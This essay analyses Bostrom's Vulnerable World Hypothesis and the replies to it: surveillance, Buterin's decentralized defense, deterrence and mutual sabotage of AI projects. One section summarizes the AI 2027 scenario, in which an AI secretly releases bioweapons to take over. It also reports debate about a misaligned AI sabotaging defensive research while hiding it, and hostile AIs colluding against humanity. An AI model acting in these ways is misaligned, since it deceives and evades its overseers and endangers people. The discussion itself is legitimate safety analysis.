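Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what such policing could look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI classifies the wearer's hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. If anything looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station, who can question the wearer through the tag or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may remove their tags only in places that have enough sensors of their own. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and other systems watch the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other ways people could use such a system.

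Bostrom writes that if the price fell to around $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP. He supposes this price rather than estimating what the system would cost. For roughly 8.3 billion people, the total would be about $1.16 trillion a year. That is just under 1 percent of world GDP at market exchange rates, which is roughly $120 trillion. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, world GDP is roughly $200 trillion and the share is about 0.6 percent. Bostrom adds that at $140 per person the system would plausibly save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many crimes and so reduce spending on courts and prisons.

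Staff costs would depend on the number of false alarms. Suppose the software wrongly flags each of 8 billion people once a year, and an officer needs ten minutes to check each alert. The checks would take about 1.3 billion hours a year, or 670,000 officers working 2,000 hours each. If the software wrongly flags everyone once a day, they would take more than 240 million officers. Even with one false alarm per person a year, officers would see about a million harmless alerts for each of the 8,000 real attempts, and they would have to catch almost all of the real ones.

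Bostrom acknowledges that whether surveillance can stop an attack depends on how long the attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether observers can tell them from innocent activity. Camera footage could reveal that someone is assembling a bomb at home, but a biologist making a dangerous pathogen may perform many of the same movements as one making a vaccine.

Bostrom thinks fear could make extreme measures popular. If a few great cities were destroyed, he expects the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. A milder alternative would require only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" to wear the tags, but it would miss anyone nobody had thought to list. He also warns that the full system might have to exist before the dangerous invention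 appears, since it would take years to build.

### What global governance adds

Domestic surveillance does not solve a type 2a vulnerability, because the dangerous actors are governments. Bostrom thinks it could even make matters worse, because the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. Better monitoring might make arms treaties easier to verify, but he considers it equally plausible that the overall effect would be harmful.

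A global institution could instead order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons, then send inspectors to check that none rebuilt them. It might keep an arsenal of its own in case a state broke the agreement. For type 2b, it could compel each state to cut its emissions. This would usually not require watching everybody, since emissions take time to reach dangerous levels, officials can penalize polluters afterward, and the world can tolerate a few who go unpunished.

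Some vulnerabilities require both powers, as a pathogen does if one state's refusal to police its own people endangers every other state.

Bostrom sees a clearer trend toward stronger surveillance than toward effective global governance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two ways explosive technological and economic growth could bring a global government closer. One country or coalition could become much more powerful than the rest of the world combined, or the major powers could agree on stronger institutions to manage the pace of change and avoid races with each other.

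### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and offers it as only one reason among others for these powers. He says the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He names some opposing reasons, including the danger that a pernicious ideology takes over a world government and prevents any further political progress, but does not try to weigh them.

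The policing Bostrom has in mind would need to suppress only acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, so his argument gives no reason to enforce ordinary laws more strictly.

Bostrom writes that civilization would need worldwide real-time surveillance to have a general capacity to deal with inventions that put mass destruction in the hands of individuals. A commenter on the essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* complains that critics often misread Bostrom, and says he calls mass surveillance necessary only for a pathogen that could kill billions after one malicious use. That reading is slightly too narrow, given Bostrom's claim about general capacity. In the pathogen case, though, he allows a state to use other mechanisms if they prevent malicious use just as reliably.

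Bostrom's argument therefore depends largely on the word "general". He recommends starting with partial measures, such as closer monitoring of certain laboratories, which may be enough if they cover every kind of dangerous invention that turns up.

Developing protective technology first would not be enough if destruction still had the advantage over defense at technological maturity. Bostrom raises this possibility but does not argue that it is likely.

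### Hanson's doubts about trends and extreme cases

After Bostrom released a draft, the economist Robin Hanson replied in a 2018 blog post titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He objected that he had never seen a data series showing that small groups can do ever more damage through guns, germs, computer hacking or any other means, as many people in technology claim. He later added a remark by the writer Kevin Kelly that a person working alone today cannot kill more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had compared weapons on an index of theoretical lethality. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but lethality per dollar was about the same for nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

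This is useful evidence against the claim that the world has been growing steadily more vulnerable. Bostrom's paper does not make that claim, and a single discovery could make the world more vulnerable even after a flat trend. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the American naval academy, said, speaking as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. Past experience with explosives was a poor guide because the bomb depended on different physics. Still, many inventions have not given individuals such power, and that should lower one's estimate of how often a black ball turns up.

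Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". Policy based on very unlikely but extreme scenarios may go badly, and it may be very hard to weigh extreme scenarios that favor more governance against those that favor less. Bostrom can answer that the strength of his reason for more governance depends on how probable the hypothesis is, so an unlikely danger already counts for less. But this helps only if someone can estimate that probability, and the probability of a world government that nobody can remove is also hard to estimate. Hanson's objection therefore remains a serious obstacle to any recommendation based on the hypothesis alone.

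Hanson also objected that Bostrom wrote almost nothing about the disadvantages of stronger governance. Bostrom had said little about them partly because he thought they were already well known, but Hanson replied that future conditions may create new disadvantages as well as new advantages, and that analysts should look for both. Bostrom's disclaimer that he offers no overall judgment answers a charge of bias, but it leaves the disadvantages largely unexamined.

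### Nielsen's friendly world

Nielsen takes Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis seriously enough to doubt that open, aggressive exploration of basic science should continue forever. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. He regards the two hypotheses as ends of a continuum, where a world with a one-in-three chance of ruin by default would fall somewhere in between.

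Nielsen questions whether anyone could test Bostrom's hypothesis in the usual sense, since it concerns all possible future technologies. Even if a cheap invention killed everyone, that would not prove the outcome had been nearly inevitable. Nielsen also gives the best answer to this objection, which is that a claim can become more or less plausible without a decisive test. Fire, nuclear weapons and pandemics would all have been hard to predict before people encountered or understood them. Governments must also decide how to prepare before the matter is settled.

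Nielsen also argues that the danger of a technology depends on the conditions around it. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials and firefighters, and whether a germ can start a pandemic depends partly on people's immune systems. This is a good criticism of the urn metaphor, in which each ball has a fixed color. It is a weaker criticism of the precise hypothesis, because that refers to a set of capabilities and Bostrom accepts that affordable protection can close a vulnerability.

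Nielsen suspects that there are "other ways out" besides a surveillance state, though he does not say which is most promising. Bostrom could reply that Nielsen still needs to identify a specific alternative, and that it would have to work against people who cannot be deterred. But Bostrom reaches his two remedies by ruling out other options, so his argument depends on having considered all of them. Nielsen also asks whether people could design surveillance that stops catastrophes while guaranteeing at least as much liberty as they have today.

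### Whether discovery is a draw from an urn

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that Bostrom's urn metaphor makes discovery look too random. New technologies grow out of existing ones, so he proposes mapping them as a tree, like those in strategy games, to find the dangerous branches in advance. The map would not need every detail. A mechanic can repair a car without knowing everything about each part, because it is enough to know what each group of parts does and which are likely to fail. Ćirković presents the map as an addition to Bostrom's proposals, not a refutation of them.

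Bostrom had partly anticipated the complaint. He suggested giving the balls textures that offer clues to their color and tying some of them together with elastic, so that drawing one pulls out others. A map would make those clues more useful, but it would not stop someone from taking a dangerous path, and might even help them find one. Nielsen thinks early warnings about the dangers of AI inspired several people interested in power to start what became the leading AI companies.

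Ćirković answers the objection that technology is too complex to map by listing confident predictions of impossibility that proved wrong, such as Auguste Comte's claim that nobody would ever learn what stars are made of. He admits that these examples do not show that technology can be mapped. Leahy's mistake suggests that even well-informed people could draw a map that omits the most important branch.

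Ćirković also proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant part of the apocalyptic residual, in which case gradually increasing surveillance could create more of the people it was meant to stop. He names this second concern after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after suffering under a totalitarian regime. He draws on fiction and on scholarship about totalitarian ideology, and does not estimate the size of the effect.

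If surveillance led more people to attempt attacks, this would matter most while surveillance was weak. The expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed, so surveillance that stops half of all attempts but doubles their number achieves nothing. A system that let through only one attempt in a million would still greatly reduce the danger if attempts doubled, but a government would have to pass through the weaker stages to build it.

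## Buterin's case for decentralized defense

Buterin would avoid building such a system at all. He wants attacks to fail more often, so that it matters less who attempts them. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he prefers defenses that "armor the sheep" to ones that "hunt down all the wolves".

Buterin's program depends on the idea that people can choose the direction of technology as well as its speed. *My techno-optimism* compares three views. Opponents of technology see a safe past and a dystopian future, while accelerationists see a dangerous past and a utopian future. Buterin agrees that the past was dangerous but sees several possible futures, some of them bad, and he doesn't expect the pursuit of profit to lead automatically to the good ones. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, likewise treats supplying enough safety as a recurring problem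 that also arises with genetic engineering and nanotechnology.

The "acc" in d/acc stands for acceleration, and the "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. "Differential" means speeding up some technologies more than others. A technology belongs in the program if it shifts the balance toward defense without giving more power to a central authority.

### Mountains, islands and free government

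Buterin supports his claim that free institutions do best where defense is easy with historical examples. In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he credits Switzerland's mountains with protecting its liberal government in many periods, including the roughly four years when Nazi forces surrounded it. He also cites Sarah Paine's theory of maritime and continental powers, in which an island power such as Britain is secure enough to value trade, openness and democracy, while people on the Mongolian steppe had to conquer or be conquered. *d/acc* adds the example of Zomia, a highland region of Southeast Asia where people long lived largely beyond the reach of lowland states.

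Such a link is plausible. A country that is hard to invade can manage with a smaller army, which leaves its rulers with fewer soldiers to use against their own people. Natural barriers may also let a small free state survive beside a large hostile one.

But Buterin picked these examples, and others count against his argument. Afghanistan's mountains have helped it resist foreign armies, but it has not had a lasting liberal government. Japan, an island country, was ruled by shoguns who restricted foreign trade for more than two centuries. Mongolia, which lies on the steppe, has held competitive elections since the 1990s. French troops conquered Switzerland in 1798 despite its mountains, and Britain used the navy that protected its own liberties to rule other people abroad.

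None of this refutes a claim about tendencies. To test one, Buterin would have to compare the governments of many defensible and exposed places while controlling for wealth, trade and religion, and he does not attempt this. His examples support the weaker claim that natural barriers can help a free government survive, but they give little reason to think that barriers create one.

*d/acc* also gives medieval castles as a counterexample to the idea that easy defense is enough for freedom. A castle made defense easy for the lord who owned it, but the peasants outside depended on his protection. Buterin therefore asks for decentralization as well, so that the means of defense do not belong to only a few people.

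The comparison with terrain is also limited because a mountain range can keep an army out of a valley but can't stop someone inside the valley from releasing a pathogen. Technology would have to protect neighbors from each other.

### Four domains of defense

Buterin divides defense into the physical and digital worlds and splits each in two.

Large-scale physical defense includes military protection and the ability to survive disruption. Buterin cites Starlink, a working satellite network that keeps people online with much less infrastructure on the ground. He wants similar independence in electricity and food, because he expects most deaths in a serious nuclear war to come from broken supply chains rather than explosions or radiation. Starlink meets only half of his standard of decentralized defense, since one company, SpaceX, controls it.

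Biological defense is physical defense on a small scale. Laboratories can already look for unusual pathogens in wastewater without testing individuals. Buterin wants many independent groups to do this monitoring with open tools, so that no government could hide an outbreak in its country.

Cyberdefense covers attacks in which any reasonable person would agree who the attacker is. Digital signatures, for example, let a browser confirm that it has reached the real website rather than an impostor's copy. Buterin is also enthusiastic about zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact while revealing almost nothing else. A visitor could prove to a website that they are a unique person, not one of a million automated accounts, without saying who they are.

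Information defense deals with scams, fraud and misinformation, where people may disagree about who is deceiving whom. Buterin's favorite example is Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that lets users attach corrections or context to other people's posts. X displays a note when users who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Anyone can inspect the algorithm, and no official decides what is true. Buterin acknowledges that many people consider Community Notes far from sufficient.

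### Why the three parts belong together

Nielsen (2023) observed in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that Buterin's program combines ideas often thought to conflict. Buterin defends the combination by describing what goes wrong when each part is missing.

Buterin thinks decentralized acceleration without any special attention to defense might prevent dictatorship by whichever group its supporters fear most. But the risk of a catastrophe or a self-appointed permanent protector would remain, and AI systems could still disempower humans in general.

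Buterin rejects others' proposals to accelerate defense under central control because the center is often itself a source of risk. He sees centralization as a spectrum, from Bostrom's freedom tags to the mild but still harmful case of biotechnology companies that resist public scrutiny of their products.

One could decentralize defense and also slow technology down. Buterin objects that technology has done so much good that delaying it would be enormously harmful. He points out that Germany was a much better place to live in 1955 than in 1930, even though the Second World War came in between. He also argues that a slowdown is unstable without totalitarian control, because whoever finds a deniable way to cheat gets ahead. He concedes that restraint can work for a time and in some areas, and cites the success so far of efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

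The three goals can still conflict. A company that gives away its designs and avoids controlling its users has fewer ways to make money, so decentralization can slow the development of the defenses that Buterin wants to accelerate. He admits that his approach makes many ordinary business models difficult. He proposes funding such work as a public good, using methods that no central planner controls.

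One of these methods, quadratic funding, adds money to private donations in a way that favors projects with many supporters. It tends to reward popularity, so obscure but essential software may get nothing. In Buterin's newer scheme, deep funding, jurors make narrow comparisons, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. AI models fill in the comparisons that no juror made, and the organizers give most weight to the models that best match the jurors' answers. Deep funding may distribute money more sensibly, but someone still has to provide the money.

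### A pathogen that infects eighteen people

In the interview, Buterin imagines a plague to show how the parts would work together. It kills 45 percent of the people it infects, each carrier infects 18 others, and symptoms take a long time to appear. Today, he says, it would reach every major city before anyone started thinking about a response.

R₀ is the average number of people each carrier infects when nobody is immune or protected. An outbreak shrinks only if precautions bring the actual number below 1. If R₀ is 18, defenders must prevent more than 17 of every 18 infections, or 94.4 percent.

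Buterin's first layer is early detection by monitoring wastewater and reports of illness on social media, which he thinks might have revealed Covid a month sooner. The second is clean air. Filters or ultraviolet light could remove a typical airborne particle from a room in about a minute instead of an hour, and he suggests that this might reduce the 18 to 9 or less. Nasal sprays and rapidly designed vaccines come next. He imagines a "bio printer" in every village that could make the vaccines.

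After clean air has cut the average number of people each case infects to 9, three more independent halvings leave it at 1.1, so the disease still spreads. A fourth leaves it at 0.6. Over ten rounds of infection, three halvings would let 1,000 cases grow to about 3,200, while four would shrink them to about 3. Several mediocre defenses can therefore stop a disease that none could stop alone, but losing even one may let it spread again.

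In his 2025 post, Buterin proposes a different combination, in which better air cuts transmission fourfold, immediate quarantine of infected people cuts it threefold, and stronger immune defenses in the airways cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission 18-fold, bringing an R₀ of 18 down to 1, where an outbreak on average neither grows nor shrinks. If clean air achieved only the twofold cut he suggested in 2024, cases would double with each round of infection. He says his figures are far from the theoretical best.

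Multiplying the factors also assumes the layers fail independently. Suppose clean air has reduced the number to 9 for everyone, people mix evenly, and nine people in ten use each of four further measures, each of which halves its users' chance of infection. If people who skip one measure are no more likely to skip another, the number falls to 9 × 0.55⁴, or about 0.8, and the outbreak dies out. But if the same tenth of the population skips all four, the number falls only to 9 × (0.9/16 + 0.1), or about 1.4, and the outbreak grows.

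Passive defenses such as filters help with this problem because they protect people who make no effort. Fear would help too. Buterin thinks that if Covid had killed 45 percent of those infected, everyone would have agreed to close everything down within the first two months. But a disease with a long incubation period could spread widely before anyone was afraid.

*d/acc* includes a milder story, set in 2042, in which 60 percent of people wear masks when a pocket air tester detects a new virus and stay home if they test positive. Together with heavy air filtering, this ends the pandemic in two months. Even if the precautions worked perfectly for those who took them, they could prevent only 60 percent of infections, so filtering must have reduced the average number of people each case infects to below 2.5. For the pathogen that starts at 18, filtering would have to cut transmission more than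 sevenfold.

Buterin's factors are rough guesses, not trial results, and removing particles from a room is different from preventing infections in a population. If 60 percent of infections occur in buildings with cleaned air, the cleaning must prevent five-sixths of those infections to halve the total. A fourfold cut would be impossible if more than a quarter of infections happened outside those buildings.

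Modest filtering is less useful against highly contagious diseases. Under one common assumption, the chance of infection is 1 − e^(−*d*), where *d* is the dose someone inhales. At a dose of 3 the chance is 95 percent, and halving the dose only lowers it to 78 percent. Cutting the dose sixtyfold, roughly what Buterin's change from an hour to a minute could achieve, would lower it to about 5 percent. The protection therefore depends heavily on whether builders install powerful systems or weak ones.

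Covid also gives some reason for caution. Buterin says the first vaccines reduced symptoms but did little to prevent transmission. He complained in 2024 that governments were neglecting air filtering and newer vaccines, even though many useful measures required no coercion and would cost the public perhaps $5 billion at most. If a pandemic that had just killed millions didn't lead to that investment, cheap and effective defenses may still go unbuilt.

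### When the attacker is a superior AI

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario with a far more capable attacker than any terrorist group. In its darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 secretly infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons in 2030, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill most of the survivors.

Buterin mainly objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly the same. Yet the scenario also predicts cures for cancer and aging by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters. Routine genetic sequencing of viruses in the environment would make it much harder to silently infect the whole world.

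Buterin acknowledges that a war against such an AI would be extremely dangerous for humans even with good defenses. But he thinks a high probability that an attack would partly fail could deter an AI that already held a powerful position and had much to lose.

This defense has three preconditions. Local authorities that Consensus-1 does not control must run physical security. Consensus-1 must not be able to disable all their defenses at once by hacking. And it must not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to build defenses.

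Buterin acknowledges that he is more optimistic about cybersecurity than most experts. He expects an attacker with exclusive access to a superintelligent bug finder to do well at first. But if everyone has such tools, developers can find the flaws before they release their code. Garfinkel and Dafoe found this pattern when both sides invest heavily in finding the same flaws. Buterin expects errors to persist in unimportant software and wherever human intentions are hard to specify, but not in the systems that keep people alive.

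To defend against persuasion, Buterin wants individuals to have AI assistants that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. A superhuman persuader would then face a person helped by a slightly weaker AI. Getting everyone to adopt these assistants would take too long in the scenario, so he suggests starting with politicians, civil servants and the programmers who make the crucial decisions.

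Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that in the darker ending nobody has learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone, though the leading company wrongly believes it has. In the same discussion, Abram Demski objected that all the best AIs in the scenario belong to one coalition. These AIs would also invent the defensive technologies, so they could fail to produce any that threatened their plans, or produce poor versions.

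Tom Davidson thought humans might notice if an AI sabotaged defensive work. Employees could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and compare its list with one from human experts. If the AI missed an excellent idea, they would have evidence of sabotage and could train against it. Kokotajlo doubted this would work, because the AI could fund many impressive projects while neglecting the few that mattered, and people would not agree on whether that proved bad intent.

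They also disagreed about how large a lead would be decisive. Kokotajlo feared that defenders whose AI was six months behind would lose. Davidson replied that an attacker would need years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover, so six months seemed tolerable. Lukas Finnveden added that several hostile AIs might cooperate against humanity and divide the gains, in which case having several powerful AIs would not be enough and at least one would have to be trustworthy.

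These objections do not defeat Buterin's argument if several independent and trustworthy AIs stay near the frontier, but they show that decentralized defense gives little protection once one hostile coalition is far ahead. Buterin largely agrees, since he says defense is unrealistic precisely when one actor gets far ahead of everybody else. He concludes that society should prevent this by spreading access to AI, though he does not endorse speeding up the most advanced systems just because they are open.

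Whether rivals can stay close depends on how AI improves. In the 2024 interview, Buterin explained that if every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between them stay constant. If an AI's percentage growth rate rises with its capability, a small lead widens. In a simple model where that rate is proportional to capability, a leader that starts 10 percent ahead is eleven times as capable as the follower by the time the follower's own capability has grown tenfold. A sudden discovery could have a similar effect. Buterin therefore called a world of many AIs attractive on any normal political theory but possibly very unstable.

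Buterin has continued to argue against concentration. According to ForkLog, he wants every serious project to have a "decentralization model" alongside its business model. His example is Lido, a pool that controls 24 percent of the currency that users have staked to help run Ethereum. He does not consider Lido a threat to the network despite its size, because its governance is distributed and many independent operators take part.

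In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* reported Buterin's objection to Plan C, a proposal for safety-minded laboratories to seek a lead over less trusted developers and then push for a worldwide halt. He warned that the plan could create mistrust even among these laboratories, and argued for wider defensive capacity and broader access to models that anyone can download.

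### Too little time

The most compelling critique of his first essay, in Buterin's view, came from people who work on AI safety. They accepted that the defenses he proposed would be valuable if powerful AI were half a century away. But if general human-level AI were three years away and superintelligence three years after that, they argued, nobody could build enough of those defenses in time, so society would also have to slow down the dangerous work.

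Buterin accepts much of this. He says superintelligence would be safer in ten years than in three, and safer still in thirty. To slow the most dangerous work, he would start with liability for people who use AI harmfully and for companies that develop it or offer it as a service. He also suggests making owners liable for equipment that an AI takes over while causing a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure their computers and laboratories. If liability were too weak, he would support an emergency "soft pause" on industrial AI hardware.

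He considers these measures temporary because what requires a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years. Buying time is therefore useful only if people use it to build lasting protection. He also thinks powerful AI could arrive in five, fifty or five hundred years, and that it is sensible to prepare for each possibility.

This is a good reason to begin defensive work now, but it also means that defense alone may fail if AI arrives soon. Liability also has gaps. A court could not make anyone pay damages after civilization had ended, and lawsuits largely cannot reach militaries, which Buterin thinks are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

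Yudkowsky, who also took part in the discussion of Buterin's reply, doubted that society builds defenses in advance even when it has time. He noted that some people had developed psychosis linked to conversations with AI, yet no one had built an AI beforehand to talk them out of it.

### Defenses that help attackers

Some defensive tools also help attackers. A program that finds flaws in software can help someone exploit them, and a shield can protect an aggressor from retaliation. Buterin is particularly wary of military technology. It helped Ukraine, which had almost no navy, cheaply destroy about a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, but someone who develops weapons to help one country cannot know who will use them in the next war.

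Buterin generally favors tools that are naturally better at protecting than at destroying. An air filter clearly qualifies, but a village bio printer is a harder case because equipment that can make new vaccines in thousands of places might also help people make something dangerous. Bostrom would instead limit DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers. Local production would make communities less dependent on distant factories, but here decentralization may conflict with safety.

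Buterin also fears that people will label whatever they were already building as defensive. He has seen this happen after his posts about Ethereum, and jokes that people change 10 percent of what they do and 90 percent of how they describe it. He says the same could happen to any ideology, which is true, but he doesn't оffer a way to check whether the label fits.

Buterin adds that central defenses have a similar weakness, because a powerful AI could take over a surveillance network and use it to attack. Kokotajlo agrees that protecting potential victims is preferable when possible, but he would decide case by case. He points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they can't make everyone impossible to kill.

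### Dangers with no known defense

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, suggested that biology may be harder to defend than software because engineers can patch a program almost immediately, but nobody can rewrite the human body to remove a weakness that a pathogen exploits. Buterin replied that both offense and defense could advance in sudden jumps. Powerful air cleaning could reduce the danger from many diseases at once, while advanced nanotechnology might create threats that nobody would know how to counter.

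Buterin admits that his biological defenses do not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or "mirror life". Immune systems might fail to recognize mirror life because it is built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary organisms. He answers that neither threat could produce the sudden, complete victory in *AI 2027*, and that it is "intuitively much more clear" how to defend against them. This is his weakest reply, because he does not describe the defenses. His most ambitious suggestion is to upload human minds and keep backups, which would make bodies replaceable but depends on technology that may never exist.

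His standard of success is also incomplete. The prospect of partial failure might deter an AI that wants to keep its power, but it would not deter Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. An attack that killed a fifth of the world's people before defenders stopped it would leave humanity alive but still exceed Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation.

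## The case for deterrence and mutual restraint among several powers

No existing defense could protect a country's cities from a large nuclear attack, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Defenders of deterrence take this as evidence that several powers can live with offense dominance, here meaning that attack takes far fewer resources than protection. Each power only needs to ensure that an attacker would lose more than it gained. Nobody has to police everyone else or wait for a defense that may be impossible. The record is encouraging, but it is a single history, and luck may have played a part.

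### How a threat can do the work of a shield

A shield makes an attack fail. A threat of retaliation leaves the attack just as likely to succeed but gives the attacker a reason not to try. This takes three things:

1. Enough of the victim's forces survive a first strike to hit back.
2. The victim can identify the attacker.
3. The attacker values something the victim can hit, such as its cities, its army or its own life.

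The attacker must also expect the victim to carry out the threat. Let *G* be what the attacker would gain and *L* what retaliation would cost it. An attacker who weighs expected gains against expected losses holds back when

*s* × *i* × *w* × *L* > *G*,

where *s* is the chance that enough forces survive, *i* the chance that the victim identifies the attacker, and *w* the chance that the victim then strikes back. If the loss would be ten times the gain, the three chances multiplied together only have to exceed 10 percent. With *s* and *i* at 90 percent and *w* at 50 percent, they come to about 40 percent, so the threat works even though the attacker thinks the victim may well lose its nerve.

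Deterrence can hold even if few weapons survive an attack. If an attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 400 warheads, and each attempt succeeded or failed independently, the chance of destroying all of them would be about 2 percent. The real chance could be higher, because a single flaw in the command system could disable many warheads at once. But Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, doubts that an early artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI that exceeds humans in every strategically important domain, could disarm a nuclear power. Governments can cut their command networks off from outside computers, and an attempt to jam launchers with tiny drones would probably miss some. He thinks dozens of warheads could remain.

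### Where retaliation fails

The same inequality implies that deterrence fails against Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. *L* is close to zero for these actors, so a bigger arsenal does nothing to restrain them.

Anonymity lowers *i*. Radar can show where a missile came from, but a pathogen that turns up in a dozen airports may not reveal who made it. In the example above, cutting the chance of identification from 90 to 10 percent lowers the product to 4.5 percent, and the attack becomes worthwhile. Blaming the wrong party is also dangerous, since a third party could provoke a war by making an attack look like someone else's.

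In Bostrom's "safe first strike", *s* falls toward zero and the threat disappears.

Deterrence also has to keep working for every pair of rivals. Nine nuclear states make 36 pairs. If each pair had one chance in a thousand of a nuclear war each year, the chance of at least one such war would be 3.5 percent a year and about 97 percent over a century. Most pairs have no serious quarrel, so the real figure may be much lower. Still, to be equally safe, a world of many nuclear powers needs far more reliable deterrence between each pair than a world of two.

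Deterrence and mutual restraint remain a method for governments, each of which would still have to police its own citizens. Powers could hold one another responsible for attacks that start on their soil. This would give each a strong reason to police well, but only if investigators could trace the attacks.

### Deudney's union without a ruler

The political scientist Daniel Deudney thinks security requires more than threats. In *Bounding Power* (2007) he sets out republican security theory, which builds on a tradition running from the ancient city republics to the American founders. In that tradition, people are in danger both from unrestrained neighbors under anarchy and from an unrestrained ruler under hierarchy. Deudney calls his alternative "negarchy", an order whose members restrain one another and any common institutions they create.

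How much restraint people need depends on what Deudney calls violence interdependence, their capacity to do each other serious harm. Medieval France and China could safely ignore each other because neither could reach the other. Anarchy becomes too dangerous when this capacity is high, and nuclear weapons have made it high across the whole planet. Deudney therefore accepts much of the argument for common institutions, but he rejects a world ruler with a monopoly of force because that would bring back the danger of despotism.

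His main example is the United States from 1787 to 1861. The Constitution barred the states from making treaties with foreign powers, or from keeping troops in peacetime without the consent of Congress. But the federal army was small, the states kept their militias, and several branches of government shared the power to use force. It was hard for any state to attack another, or for the federal government to crush them all. For nuclear powers, the same approach would involve inspections, limits on arsenals, and procedures that keep any one leader from launching on impulse.

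The American example ended in a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people and left the federal government much stronger. This shows a problem with the theory. If a union cannot enforce its rules, a determined member can break them, as Japan did when it abandoned the naval limits it had accepted in 1922. But if the union can overpower any member, it starts to resemble the ruler it was supposed to replace. Deudney proposes dividing control over the union's force. This may work, but it would also make the force slower to use, which would help prevent a hasty war but hinder the response to a pathogen.

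Getting states to accept such limits is difficult even when all of them would gain. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the rivalry between the United States and China over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. In the simplest version, where each government chooses only once, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Cooperation is usually easier when games of this kind are repeated, because a player who cheats can expect to be punished later. But a state that expects to win outright has no reason to fear later punishment.

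### Deterring a grab for sole control of AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes deterring states from seeking sole control of superintelligence. It argues that a state with such control could dominate everyone else, or destroy them if it lost control of the system. Because of these dangers, the paper argues, rivals would sabotage the project first, and the expectation of sabotage would discourage anyone from starting it. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction".

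Rivals would begin with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centers and eventually wider hostilities. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja argue that such threats are practical today because data centers for the most advanced AI are too large and hot to hide underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and design their own successors.

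MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Sabotage would come before the feared attack, so it does not require forces that can survive one. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the saboteur need not be identifiable, because a developer who expects the project to fail has reason to hold back regardless of who would sabotage it. But MAIM does require rivals to be able to see a dangerous project in time and reach it.

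The proposal does not cover terrorists. For them, the strategy calls for nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities out of their hands. The strategy therefore combines several powers at the top with tight control below them.

### Would a rival back down?

Critics have focused on the trigger for sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that the approach to superintelligence may include no event as unmistakable as a nuclear attack. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that a state could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Waiting for full automation of AI research before acting would also leave almost no margin for error.

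Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence often works without exact limits. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no state seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. A state could also use mild sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far. This is a fair answer if events move slowly enough for warnings. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, and their case depends heavily on that estimate.

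Another objection is that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop its project. According to Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a state that stops loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose success would be worth a hundred times what the project costs, and a failed attempt would lose only the project. Racing is then worthwhile on average unless sabotage works more than 99 percent of the time.

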